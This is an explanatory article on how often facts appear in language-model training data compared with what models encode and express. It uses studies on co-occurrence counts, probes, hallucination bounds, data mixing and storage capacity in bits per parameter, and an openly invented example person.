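# What trained models encode compared with what their training data contained

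## What counts as exposure, encoding and expression

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and whatever the finished model outputs about the world without looking anything up derives from that training. On average, models reproduce a fact more reliably when it occurs more often in the writing, but frequency is often a poor guide to whether a model will get a particular fact right. Models miss some facts whose parts appear together in more than a thousand documents, and get right some facts about people or places whose names appear once.

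In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, complete the sentence "Bell Labs is owned by". GPT-J answered Google, but the correct answer is Nokia. The Pile, the 800-gigabyte text collection GPT-J was trained on, contains 1,744 documents that mention both Bell Labs and Nokia and 5,167 that mention both Bell Labs and Google. The test made the question easier by limiting the choices to names that correctly answer some question about the same relation.

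GPT-J is old and small by present standards. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but they still make them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, could supply 95 to 98 percent of the facts when the prompt included the original passage up to the missing name. When asked plain questions, without extra reasoning steps, the same models failed on 26 to 34 percent.

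Any conclusion about Bell Labs depends on what the figure of 1,744 documents counts, since it doesn't show that any of them names the owner. The claim "GPT-J doesn't know who owns Bell Labs" could also mean several things.

### From text to parameters to hidden states

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes the common design. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("preposterous" might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous"). At each position, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, usually 30,000 to 250,000 tokens, comes next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and slightly adjusts the model's parameters so that it would give that token a higher probability. Parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output, and a large model has many billions.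 The model keeps its parameters after training but not the text, so if it can reproduce a fact with no document in its input, the parameters must somehow carry the information it needs.

A model passes its input through roughly 10 to 100 layers of computation to predict the next token. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer updates that vector by mixing in information from other tokens. A *hidden state* is the vector at one layer and one position while the network processes an input. The network computes new hidden states for every input, while its parameters stay the same. It uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software then either picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random drawing, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

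Next-token training doesn't mark sentences as facts or directly reward truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that even a model trained on error-free text would produce some errors. Researchers supply their own definition of a fact. Most write it as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa), and test a model by having it complete a sentence with the object left out, such as "The capital of Canada is". Calderon and colleagues use a looser definition, a proposition that links two entities in a fixed order, because sentences in real documents often express relations that no single label covers.

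### Four ways to count an exposure

An *exposure count* is the number of times a detail occurs in the text or images on which a model trained. Everything hangs on which detail. Take an invented example: Maren Oskvig, a bridge engineer who was born in Tartu and spent her career in Riga. In an equally invented training corpus,

- 5,000 documents mention her;
- 400 documents mention both her and Tartu;
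- 60 differently worded sentences state that she was born in Tartu;
- one of those sentences, a line from an encyclopedia that other sites reprint, occurs in 40 exact copies.

If the other 59 sentences occur once each, the corpus states her birthplace 99 times. So researchers who write that the model "saw the fact" 5,000, 400, 99, 60 or 40 times may all be describing the same corpus.

The number of mentions counted depends on the search method. A search for "Maren Oskvig" misses "Dr Oskvig" and "she", while a search for every possible alias brings in other people. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled mentions in English Wikipedia, including pronouns, with an identifier for the entity each one refers to, and compared lookup by identifier with ordinary text search. Text search does not distinguish Buffalo the city from the football team or the animal. As more passages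 were retrieved, at least 97 percent of those found by identifier concerned the right entity, but the share fell to 84 percent for exact search on the standard name and to 27 percent for a search that included aliases and ignored capitalisation.

Exposure to a person can be counted over all her names or over just one. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) did both for the open model Pythia-12B and found that both counts correlate with accuracy, the count over all names more strongly. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat an entity as occurring once in training if the exact string of its name occurs once, and they concede that string matching can miss paraphrases. Outsiders can't count occurrences in the training data of closed models, so Calderon and colleagues use how many people visit the Wikipedia page as a guess at exposure.

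The 400 in the example is a count of *co-occurrence*, meaning that the subject and object appear in the same document or training sequence. Researchers use it as a proxy for a statement of the fact because counting it over a whole corpus takes little computation. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), where "long-tail" refers to the many facts that each occur only rarely, treats a document as relevant to the question of Dante's birthplace if it mentions both Dante and Florence. The proxy works fairly well. Gottesman and colleagues compared five measures: the number of passages that mention the subject, the answer, or both, and the page views for each of the two. The number of passages mentioning both tracked their largest model's accuracy best.

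Finding an answer string in the training data is still only a stand-in for exposure to the answer. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, measured how often the two differ on 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, they retrieved up to 100 likely documents from the training corpus of a small open model, searched them for the answer string, and had another language model judge whether the surrounding text answered the question. They found the string for 73.9 percent of questions and text judged to answer the question for 66.2 percent. In one false match, the question asked whom Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself" is about and the expected answer was Rihanna, but the document was about Icelandic musicians who had worked with her.

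Co-occurrence counts can also miss facts that a text states. A text may call Oskvig "the designer of the harbour bridge" and give her birthplace without printing her name next to Tartu. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) makes the stronger claim that a model can learn that two words go together without learning the relation between them. Kang and Choi's results are a reason to take this claim seriously. They tested a rule that ignores the relation in the question and picks, from the permitted answers, the word that shares the most documents with the subject. The rule got about 60 percent of their facts right, as many as GPT-J did under the same restriction.

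The 60 wordings and the 40 copies may affect a model differently. Repeated copies make *verbatim memorization*, the ability to continue a training passage word for word, more likely. A model could complete the encyclopedia's line about Oskvig perfectly and still fail to answer a question that uses other words. Experiments are needed to test whether models learn more from varied statements than from repeated ones, and a single count of 99 exposures can't show this because it combines the two.

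### Four things "the model knows it" can mean

Suppose someone trains a model on this corpus and announces that it knows where Oskvig was born.

The claim may be that a probe can find the birthplace. A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on hidden states to predict some property of the input or the answer. Here they would feed the model thousands of names of people with known birthplaces, record the hidden state at the end of each name, fit the probe on most of the names and test it on the rest, Oskvig among them. If it outputs Tartu well above chance, her birthplace is *decodable*: a probe can recover it from hidden states, whether or not the model itself does anything with it. (A probe can also score well by picking up what kinds of surname go with what kinds of town, hence the need for controls.)

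The claim may instead be that the model uses the information when it computes an answer, but finding the information with a probe doesn't show this. If researchers alter the hidden state so that the probe no longer finds Tartu in it, and every probability stays the same when they ask for the birthplace again, then the answer didn't depend on that information, even though the hidden state had contained it.

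Suppose the same intervention on a second model cuts the probability of "Tartu" from 30 percent to 5. That model does use the birthplace it has stored. But "Riga" already had a probability of 45 percent before the intervention, because so many documents place Oskvig in Riga, and software that picks the most probable answer prints "Riga". The stored birthplace is used but not *expressed*, meaning that it does not appear in the model's answers under ordinary questioning. Something similar may have happened with Nokia and Google, but we can't tell from document counts alone.

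A third model answers Tartu every time, which is wrong because Oskvig was born in Pärnu. The model expresses exactly what its training text states, but all 60 sentences trace back to an error in one obituary. A true statement can also become false after training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example that Argentina's men's football team are world champions, which was true from 2022 until the 2026 final. A model trained during that period will keep producing the statement.

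A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model encoded the fact or that its training data contained it. A model that has stored nothing specific about Oskvig may guess Tartu from the sound of her name, and a grader will mark the answer correct.

*Encoded* is the most difficult of the three terms to define. The definition that fits most of the research is that a model's parameters hold the information so that some hidden state or output depends on it. Nobody can read this directly from the parameters, so researchers have to test for it, and they do so in different ways. Some use probes, and others intervene on hidden states. Calderon and colleagues test only behaviour, because they had no access to the internals of commercial models and also consider the reliability of internal methods an open question.

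Expression is also hard to define, because a model may answer a question correctly at one point in training and incorrectly after more data. For this reason, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) questions whether "has learned the fact" has a clear yes-or-no meaning, and instead plots correct recall against the number of encounters with the fact.

### Producing an answer and picking one out

The form of the question matters as much as the fact. In a test of *recall*, the model must produce the detail from a cue such as "Where was Maren Oskvig born?" In a test of *recognition*, it picks the detail from a list of alternatives, such as Tartu, Riga, Turku and Vilnius. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents one fact, that Paris is the capital of France, as an open question, a sentence with a gap, a multiple-choice list and a statement to mark true or false. Recognition is easier because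 the prompt already contains the answer. A model that guesses also has a one in four chance of being right on a list of four, and a one in two chance on true or false.

Some tests fall in between. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions with answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The hint itself explains some of these corrections, because a model that has to begin with "T" can no longer say Riga. Sok and colleagues therefore call the corrected errors "cue-recoverable" and look for separate evidence that the model had encoded the answer.

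The definitions used by Calderon and colleagues show most clearly how much the choice of test can affect a result. They ask a model each question eight times and compute the share of correct answers, excluding any that a grader can't mark right or wrong. A fact counts as encoded if this share exceeds one half on *at least one* of two tasks that supply the original passage. It counts as known only if the share exceeds one half on *all four* plain questions. Two of these questions follow the order of the source (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

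A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes four out of four. If every test were equally hard, with an independent 90 percent chance of a pass, 99 percent of facts would count as encoded and 66 percent as known. Real passes cluster by fact, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the definitions still account for some of the gap between the two headline figures. Comparisons that use the same standard throughout are stronger evidence. Among facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent when the question followed the source's order and 74 percent when it reversed that order. In multiple choice, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on the reversed questions.

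### Which evidence answers which question

Researchers study the link between exposure and answers in three ways. Theoretical work derives the expected error rate for facts of a given frequency from assumptions about the data and the network's capacity. In training experiments, researchers write the facts and set the number of repetitions, so they can test whether repetition causes recall, though mostly in models small enough to train many times. Researchers also count facts in real corpora to see whether frequency correlates with accuracy in models trained on ordinary text. These counts can't show by themselves that frequency is the cause, because frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways as well.

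Researchers use probes to study what a model's hidden states contain. Comparing a probe's output with the model's own answer to the same question can show whether the right answer is decodable when the model gives a wrong one. Researchers also test people and vision models to see whether recall and recognition also diverge for pictures they have encountered many times.

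## What theory predicts about frequency and storage

Training adjusts a model more for facts that appear often and for facts the model predicts poorly. A rare fact that the model gets wrong can therefore lead to more correction than a common one it already predicts well.

### The push on a correct answer

A model computes a score for each token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into next-token probabilities. Softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. The training error at each position, the *cross-entropy loss*, is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

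Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The slope of −log p with respect to the correct token's score is −(1 − p), so each exposure pushes that score up with a strength of 1 − p. The push is close to 1 when the model gives the right token almost no chance, and it fades to nothing as the model becomes certain. If a fact comes up in a fraction f of the training examples, the average push on its answer is

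f × (1 − p)

Suppose one example in 10,000 requires Einstein's birthplace, and the model already gives "Ulm" a probability of 99 percent. The push is 0.0001 × 0.01, or 0.000001. Now suppose one example in 100,000 requires the birthplace of Maren Oskvig, the invented engineer, and the model gives "Tartu" a probability of 10 percent. The push is 0.00001 × 0.9, or 0.000009, which is nine times as large even though Oskvig's birthplace comes up one-tenth as often.

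If each fact had its own score, and learning one fact could not change another's score, frequency would affect only the speed of learning. A fact ten times rarer would need ten times as much training to reach a given probability, but the same number of exposures. How well a model learned a fact would then depend only on the number of exposures, with diminishing returns. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, solve the equations for an idealised case of this kind. Late in training, the loss is inversely proportional to training time, so halving the remaining loss requires doubling the total number of exposures.

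Real models compute each score from parameters that they also use for other facts. An update that raises the score for "Tartu" after Oskvig's name therefore shifts other scores too, and later updates for other facts can undo it. The formula ignores this interference because it gives the push on a score at one moment, with everything else held fixed. It also ignores structure shared between facts, which can let a model predict a rare fact well without many exposures to it.

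Even so, the formula implies that a repeated detail gives a smaller push when the model can copy it from earlier in the passage. Suppose an obituary names Tartu five times. At the first mention, the model can use only Oskvig's name to predict the word, gives "Tartu" 5 percent, and gets a push of 0.95. If copying raises the probability to 95 percent at the four later mentions, they add 0.05 each, and all five together push only about a fifth harder than the first alone. Zucchet and colleagues found natural examples of such copying in OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. On some passages unlike most of the text in their sample, its predictions almost matched those of the 13-billion-parameter version, and when they inspected these passages, they saw that the models were copying from context. They didn't test whether models store copied details less well, but the formula implies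 it.

A text can also mention a detail without requiring the model to predict it from the subject. In "the Tartu-born engineer Maren Oskvig", the town comes before the name, so the model is trained to predict "Oskvig" after "Tartu" but not "Tartu" after "Oskvig". If an article refers only to "her home town", the model never has to predict the town's name. Training still favors storing the detail to some extent, because it can help the model predict other words, such as a later mention of Estonia.

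Where the text varies, training doesn't push any one answer to certainty. If 70 percent of the passages containing "Oskvig worked in" continue with "Riga", the average push on "Riga" is f × (0.7 − p), which falls to zero when p reaches 0.7. Training therefore drives the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text. A model whose probabilities match those frequencies is *calibrated*. For some kinds of fact, a calibrated model must generate some made-up statements.

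### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove this for "arbitrary facts", which can't be worked out from any rule or pattern. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write many sentences like it, so a good predictor of text has to treat them as likely. But almost any new sentence of this kind that a model writes will be false.

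Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 8,000 concern 500 celebrities, and the other 2,000 concern people whose birthday appears only once. To estimate the probability that the next statement from the same source concerns someone new, Alan Turing used the share of statements whose fact has appeared exactly once, which is 20 percent here. If many people have appeared only once so far, there are probably many more who haven't appeared yet. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this share the *singleton rate*.

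About 20 percent of a calibrated model's birthday statements will be about people missing from the corpus, because the model generates such statements about as often as the source does. The corpus contains nothing about these people's birthdays, so each statement has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. About 20 percent of the model's birthday statements will therefore be wrong.

The 20 percent is a share of statements. People who appear once make up 80 percent of the people in the corpus (2,000 of 2,500), but the argument doesn't imply that a model gets 80 percent of people wrong, or even that it makes errors about the people who appear once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also gives a matching upper bound, which is the error rate of a program that stores every birthday it has seen and guesses the rest. The number of people who appear once is used only to estimate how much is missing from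 the corpus, so the result isn't evidence that one exposure is too few to learn from.

The same paper extends the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and perfect calibration, the theorem guarantees a minimum error rate of about 18 percent for 100 million examples and about 8 percent for 1 million. For the 10,000 statements above, the correction is larger than the singleton rate, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate.

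The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that test questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Relaxing these assumptions would probably raise the error rate, as the paper argues. The theorem also assumes that answers are random and independent, but relaxing that assumption can help the model. Real birthplaces correlate with surnames, languages and employers, and a model that learns these patterns will guess better than chance. The single-wording assumption also makes the singleton rate hard to measure in a real corpus. Oskvig's corpus states her birthplace 99 times, and 59 of those statements are sentences that occur only once.

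The bound doesn't cover some well-known errors, such as invented references to articles. The title of a real article usually appears in several places, such as the author's website and indexes, so few titles are singletons. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical need for models to invent references, and they mention limited capacity as another possible cause. The bound also doesn't cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

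More fundamentally, the theorem constrains only calibrated models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a database which answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Base models, which have had only next-token training, tend to be calibrated. Further training to follow instructions and avoid false statements can break this calibration, as it did for GPT-4. A finished chatbot can therefore hallucinate less often than the bound by declining to answer.

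But giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting depends on innovation, the probability a model gives to statements that its training data doesn't contain. The training data in this setting is all true, so a model can hallucinate only if it innovates. A model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, and more data alone doesn't prevent this. They also note that the setting defines truth only by the source. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia could never produce counts as a hallucination.

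Experiments support the direction of the theory's prediction. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 lists of film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year). As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. A slope of one half doesn't violate the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration. The slope also varied considerably between kinds of model, so the share of facts seen once is a poor predictor of the error rate on its own.

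Miao and Kearns then finetuned small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on invented biographies. When training one of these models, T5-small, they repeated 5 percent of the biographies ten times late in training. False statements in freely generated text fell by roughly 40 percent, while accuracy at completing a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same. The repetition seems to have affected which facts the model generated more than how many it stored. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition made hallucination worse, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 percent.

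### Prompts with several right continuations

Only one date is correct for a person's birthday, but at most positions in a text, several words could come next. After "the cat sat on the", a writer might put "mat", "floor" or "couch". Zucchet and colleagues ask how much harder a context becomes to learn when k different tokens can follow it with equal probability. Their mathematical analysis takes the hidden states as given and covers only the network's last layer, which converts them into scores.

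They find that the number of contexts this layer can store is proportional to its number of parameters divided by k. To store a context, the layer has to raise k scores instead of one, and every raised score adds noise to the predictions for other contexts. So a context with ten valid continuations takes up about as much room as ten contexts with one each. The vector at this layer also needs at least 2k numbers to represent every possible set of k continuations exactly.

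Learning is also slower, because each training example shows only one of the k continuations. Each continuation gets 1/k of the exposures, so early progress is k times slower. Late in training, the remaining loss is still roughly proportional to k. When there is more than one valid continuation, sampling also adds noise, because each update favours the continuation that happened to appear over others that are equally valid. The probabilities therefore keep fluctuating, and the loss levels off above zero.

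To test this on a whole network, they trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on 100 million tokens of artificial text. Each word in the text depended only on the two before it, so they could compare the model's predictions with the true probabilities. Among equally frequent word pairs, the model did worse on pairs that more words could follow, and it typically erred by giving some probability to words that never follow the pair. Extra parameters and longer training improved predictions about equally for all pairs, while longer hidden vectors mainly helped with pairs that many words could follow. They did not see the slow start that the theory predicts, perhaps because even the shortest training run was already past it.

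Nobody knows the true probabilities for natural text, so for that test they treated OLMo-2 13B's predictions as the truth and measured how far OLMo-2 1B's predictions differed from them. They estimated how often similar contexts had appeared in the smaller model's training data by counting nearby hidden states in a sample of text. Among contexts with the same estimated frequency, the smaller model again did worse on the more ambiguous ones. Both measures are approximate, because the 13B model makes errors of its own and the count of nearby hidden states is only a loose guide to what was in the training data.

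For factual knowledge, this suggests that a model learns more from a mention when the text leaves only one possible answer. "Maren Oskvig was" can continue in dozens of ways, but "Maren Oskvig was born in" has one right continuation, so a model may learn more about her birthplace from a few dozen direct statements than from 5,000 mentions of her. Zucchet and colleagues also suggest that networks memorize sequences with unique continuations more readily, but they did not test this.

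### When a source isn't worth the space

Developers usually train a model on a lot of web text and a little text from fact-dense sources. For example, less than 0.1 percent of the tokens used to train OLMo 2 came from Wikipedia. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can learn almost nothing from such a source, even when it has enough capacity to store all of it.

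The theory treats a fully trained model as a store with a fixed capacity of M bits, filled to minimize the average loss. In training experiments, the capacity comes to around two bits per parameter. If a fact comes up with frequency f, each bit used to store it lowers the loss by f. That reduction is the same for the first bit and the last, so a model trained only on equally frequent facts would learn steadily more of them as it grew.

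The first bits of capacity used on web text capture very common patterns and reduce the loss a lot, and each further bit reduces it less. Gu and colleagues assume, in line with measurements of real models, that the loss on web text falls in proportion to 1/M^α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The reduction from one more bit is then proportional to 1/M^(α+1). The best policy is to use capacity on web text until the next bit would reduce the loss there by less than f, and then to use it on the facts. A small model runs out of capacity before that point and stores none of the facts. A somewhat larger model uses all its remaining capacity on the facts until it has stored every one. The minimum frequency a fact needs to be stored is therefore proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

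Gu and colleagues tested the prediction by mixing web text with invented biographies, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They trained a 410-million-parameter model on mixtures that included 1.28 million biographies. When biographies made up 30 percent or less of the training tokens, the model reproduced almost none of the facts, but at 40 percent it reproduced 80 percent of them. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies learned almost nothing when the share was 25 percent or less and improved steadily above 30 percent. The jumps also appear in the loss, so they aren't just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong.

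With the share at 20 percent, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, until it had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. A theory in which only the exposure count matters does not easily explain this result. Each exposure to a fact that the model still gets wrong should produce a large update, so if accuracy barely improves after thousands of exposures, something must be undoing those updates. The most likely cause is competition from web text for the same parameters, which f × (1 − p) does not include.

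The isolated-fact theory does work where capacity is less scarce. For shares above 40 percent, the training the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach a given accuracy rose in inverse proportion as the share fell, so it needed about the same number of exposures each time. Below 40 percent, the training needed rose at least exponentially.

If frequency determines whether a fact is worth storing, deleting some of the biographies should help, because the model then sees the rest more often. In the 410-million-parameter model, keeping a random quarter of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 23.5 percent, and keeping 56.25 percent raised it to 39.8 percent. When 62.5 percent were kept, the model saw each biography too rarely, and accuracy fell back to near zero. Shortening the text also helped. With real Wikipedia biographies at 10 percent of the mixture, adding compressed versions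 that listed only name, birth date and occupation raised the number of facts learned by a factor of up to 20.

In a separate experiment, Gu and colleagues varied the frequency of biographies within one mixture and recorded how frequent a biography had to be before models of different sizes learned it. Doubling the model's size cut the required frequency by a factor of about 2.2, close to the 2.4 that the formula gives for their web text.

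The evidence for sharp thresholds comes from sources in which every entry has the same format and, in most of the experiments, the same frequency. Wikipedia mixes simple facts with complicated ones, each of which may have its own threshold, and Gu and colleagues accept that the jump may be less visible there. If a developer raised Wikipedia's share of the training data, different facts would pass their thresholds at different points, so average accuracy could rise smoothly even if the model learned each fact abruptly. Gu and colleagues also tested models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The minimum popularity a subject needed for a model to reach 60 percent accuracy was generally lower for larger models. That fits the theory, but the study measured popularity by Wikipedia page views rather than counting how often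 the facts occurred in the training data.

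## Training experiments that control how often a fact appears

Researchers can make up thousands of people, write biographies for them and train a model on the biographies. Because they invented the facts, they know exactly how many times each one appeared and don't have to estimate it from page views or text searches. They can also change that number while keeping everything else the same.

Invented facts also make it clear where a right answer came from. A model trained on web text may give Lincoln's birthplace because it can use information from his biography, or because its training data included the same question with its answer. Deleting that question doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a French version or a question about where Lincoln grew up may remain. Web text contains no such questions about a newly invented person. If researchers also choose the person's birthplace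 at random, the surname gives no clue to it, and they can calculate how often a guess would be right.

### Reciting a biography without answering questions about it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models* (Part 3.1), invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They drew the first five attributes independently at random, and the employer determined its city. Each attribute had about 50 sentence templates. In the simplest version, every person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then mentions her early years in Princeton, calling her "she" from the second sentence on.

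They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters from scratch, only on these biographies, for 540 passes through the data. Then they finetuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Finally, they asked it the same questions about the other half. Its training had included these people's biographies hundreds of times but no questions about them.

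Given a biography up to the point where an attribute began, the model predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99 percent of the time. After finetuning, it answered questions about the first half of the people almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7 percent of questions about the other half correctly. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, since always naming New York as the employer's city would be right 13.7 percent of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model with 682 million parameters, nearly 7,000 for each person, for 1,350 passes, and it failed too.

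They then changed the biographies but kept the model and training settings the same, so the model should have read about each person roughly as often as before.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the held-back half |
|---|---|
| One wording, same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random sentence order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order for everyone | 41% |
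| One wording, five random sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random sentence order | 96.6% |

Rewording the sentences helped, but reordering them helped more. The version that scored 70 percent changed the order of each person's six sentences but not their wording.

Probes on the models before finetuning suggest why. Allen-Zhu and Li fed each model biographies and recorded the last layer's hidden states at six positions, one just before each attribute. They then trained nearly linear probes to predict all six attributes from each position. In the model trained on one fixed biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2 percent of the time at the earlier positions, hardly better than guessing, but almost every time just before the employer's name. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes could predict all six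 attributes almost perfectly from the first position, before the text had mentioned any of them.

A second set of probes used hidden states from an input containing only the person's name. Across versions of the training data, the success of these probes closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions.

So both models had stored the employer, but they needed different cues to retrieve it. There are 67,200 possible birth dates for 100,000 people, so a date alone narrows the field to one or two people on average, and a date with a birth city nearly always identifies one person. In a biography with a fixed order, the model can therefore predict "Meta Platforms" from the date, city and university that come before it, without connecting the company to Anya Briar Forger. Training doesn't correct this, because the prediction is right. But a question gives the model only the name, without the cues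 it relied on. When the sentences are shuffled, the employer sometimes comes first, and the name is the only cue that always precedes it. The same explanation fits the one attribute on which the first model did fairly well. It got 33 percent of birth dates right, and the birth date always came straight after the name.

The first model could recite the employer, so it had encoded that fact, but a probe couldn't decode the employer from the name and the model didn't express it in answers. A nearly linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but finetuning also failed to extract the employer, even when Allen-Zhu and Li let it change every parameter. The probe's simplicity therefore probably doesn't explain its failure.

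A model can answer questions about a text it has seen in only one wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half, each of whom still had one fixed biography. This took many questions, four for every biography in the mixture.

Other people's biographies can have the same effect. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and finetuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their own biographies and the number of times the model saw them hadn't changed. When a Llama model wrote the biographies in a more natural style, adding celebrities raised accuracy from 10 to 76.3 percent. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia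 and books instead didn't help, so the extra text apparently has to present facts in a similar form.

### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models* (Part 3.3), used the same kind of biographies to measure how many bits of information a model can store. Identifying one of 2ⁿ equally likely options takes n bits. A birth date (out of 67,200) therefore takes about 16 bits, a birth city (out of 200) 7.6, a university (out of 300) 8.2, a major (out of 100) 6.6 and an employer (out of 263) 8. The person's pronoun adds one bit, so a biography contains about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. A model gets full credit if it predicts every attribute correctly and with certainty, and any remaining prediction error on the attributes reduces the credit. Its predictions of the surrounding words don't count.

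They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. An exposure is one biography that states a person's attributes. Each biography used newly drawn templates and a new order, so exact copies were very unlikely. With 1,000 exposures per person, models of every size stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

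These figures give a rough limit on the number of facts a model can store. A model with 1 billion parameters, twice the size of the largest tested, could store 2 billion bits. Storing which of the 160 million possible names occur adds about 2 bits per person at this scale. At just under 50 bits per person, the model could hold about 40 million people, or 200 million facts if each of the five independent attributes counts as one. If each person appeared only 100 times, it could hold about 20 million people, or 100 million facts.

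At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together, based on a word count and a guess about how much information the words carry. If they are right, the models that miss Wikipedia facts today don't miss them simply because they are too small.

The limit assumes that the model has nothing else to learn, and other text can greatly reduce it. In a further test, Allen-Zhu and Li took only one-eighth of the training tokens from the biographies of interest. The rest described 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. With 100 exposures to each person of interest, the model stored 20 times less about them than it did without the other text. With 1,000 exposures, it still stored 1.3 times less than a model given 100 exposures and no other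 text. But when the other seven-eighths repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, there was no loss. The loss therefore came from text that is hard to predict. Gu and colleagues found a similar failure when the other text came from the web.

Allen-Zhu and Li undid much of the damage by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a web page might begin with its domain name. With 100 exposures, the loss fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model wasn't told in advance which source was useful, so it must have learned during training that text with this token was worth storing. How much a model learns from 100 exposures therefore depends heavily on what surrounds the text and how the source is labelled.

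The amount a model stores is also a poor predictor of whether it can answer questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person one fixed biography and repeated it 1,000 times, the models stored only slightly less than 2 bits per parameter. The earlier models trained under these conditions could answer almost no questions. Models trained on varied biographies could answer questions about nearly everything they had stored, though those filled to capacity did modestly worse.

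### Why another study found 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training models on random text with no patterns to learn. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained exactly 11 bits and a 64-token sequence contained 704. To measure how much a model had stored, they took the number of bits in the training data and subtracted the number needed to reconstruct it with the model's help. For models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, they increased the dataset size until the amount stored stopped rising.

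Morris and colleagues count every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to use some of their capacity on English phrases that weren't counted. The biographies also required a model to recall a fact from its subject in text it hadn't seen before, whereas a model trained on random sequences only had to continue a sequence it had seen many times, with all the earlier tokens as a cue. Morris and colleagues' figure is therefore closer to a limit on verbatim memorization, and Allen-Zhu and Li's to a limit on facts a model can use. The studies also differ in training length and model size, and neither tests how much each difference contributes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the higher figure as a refinement of the lower one and combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits, but measuring memorization of random strings more accurately doesn't show how many facts a model can hold.

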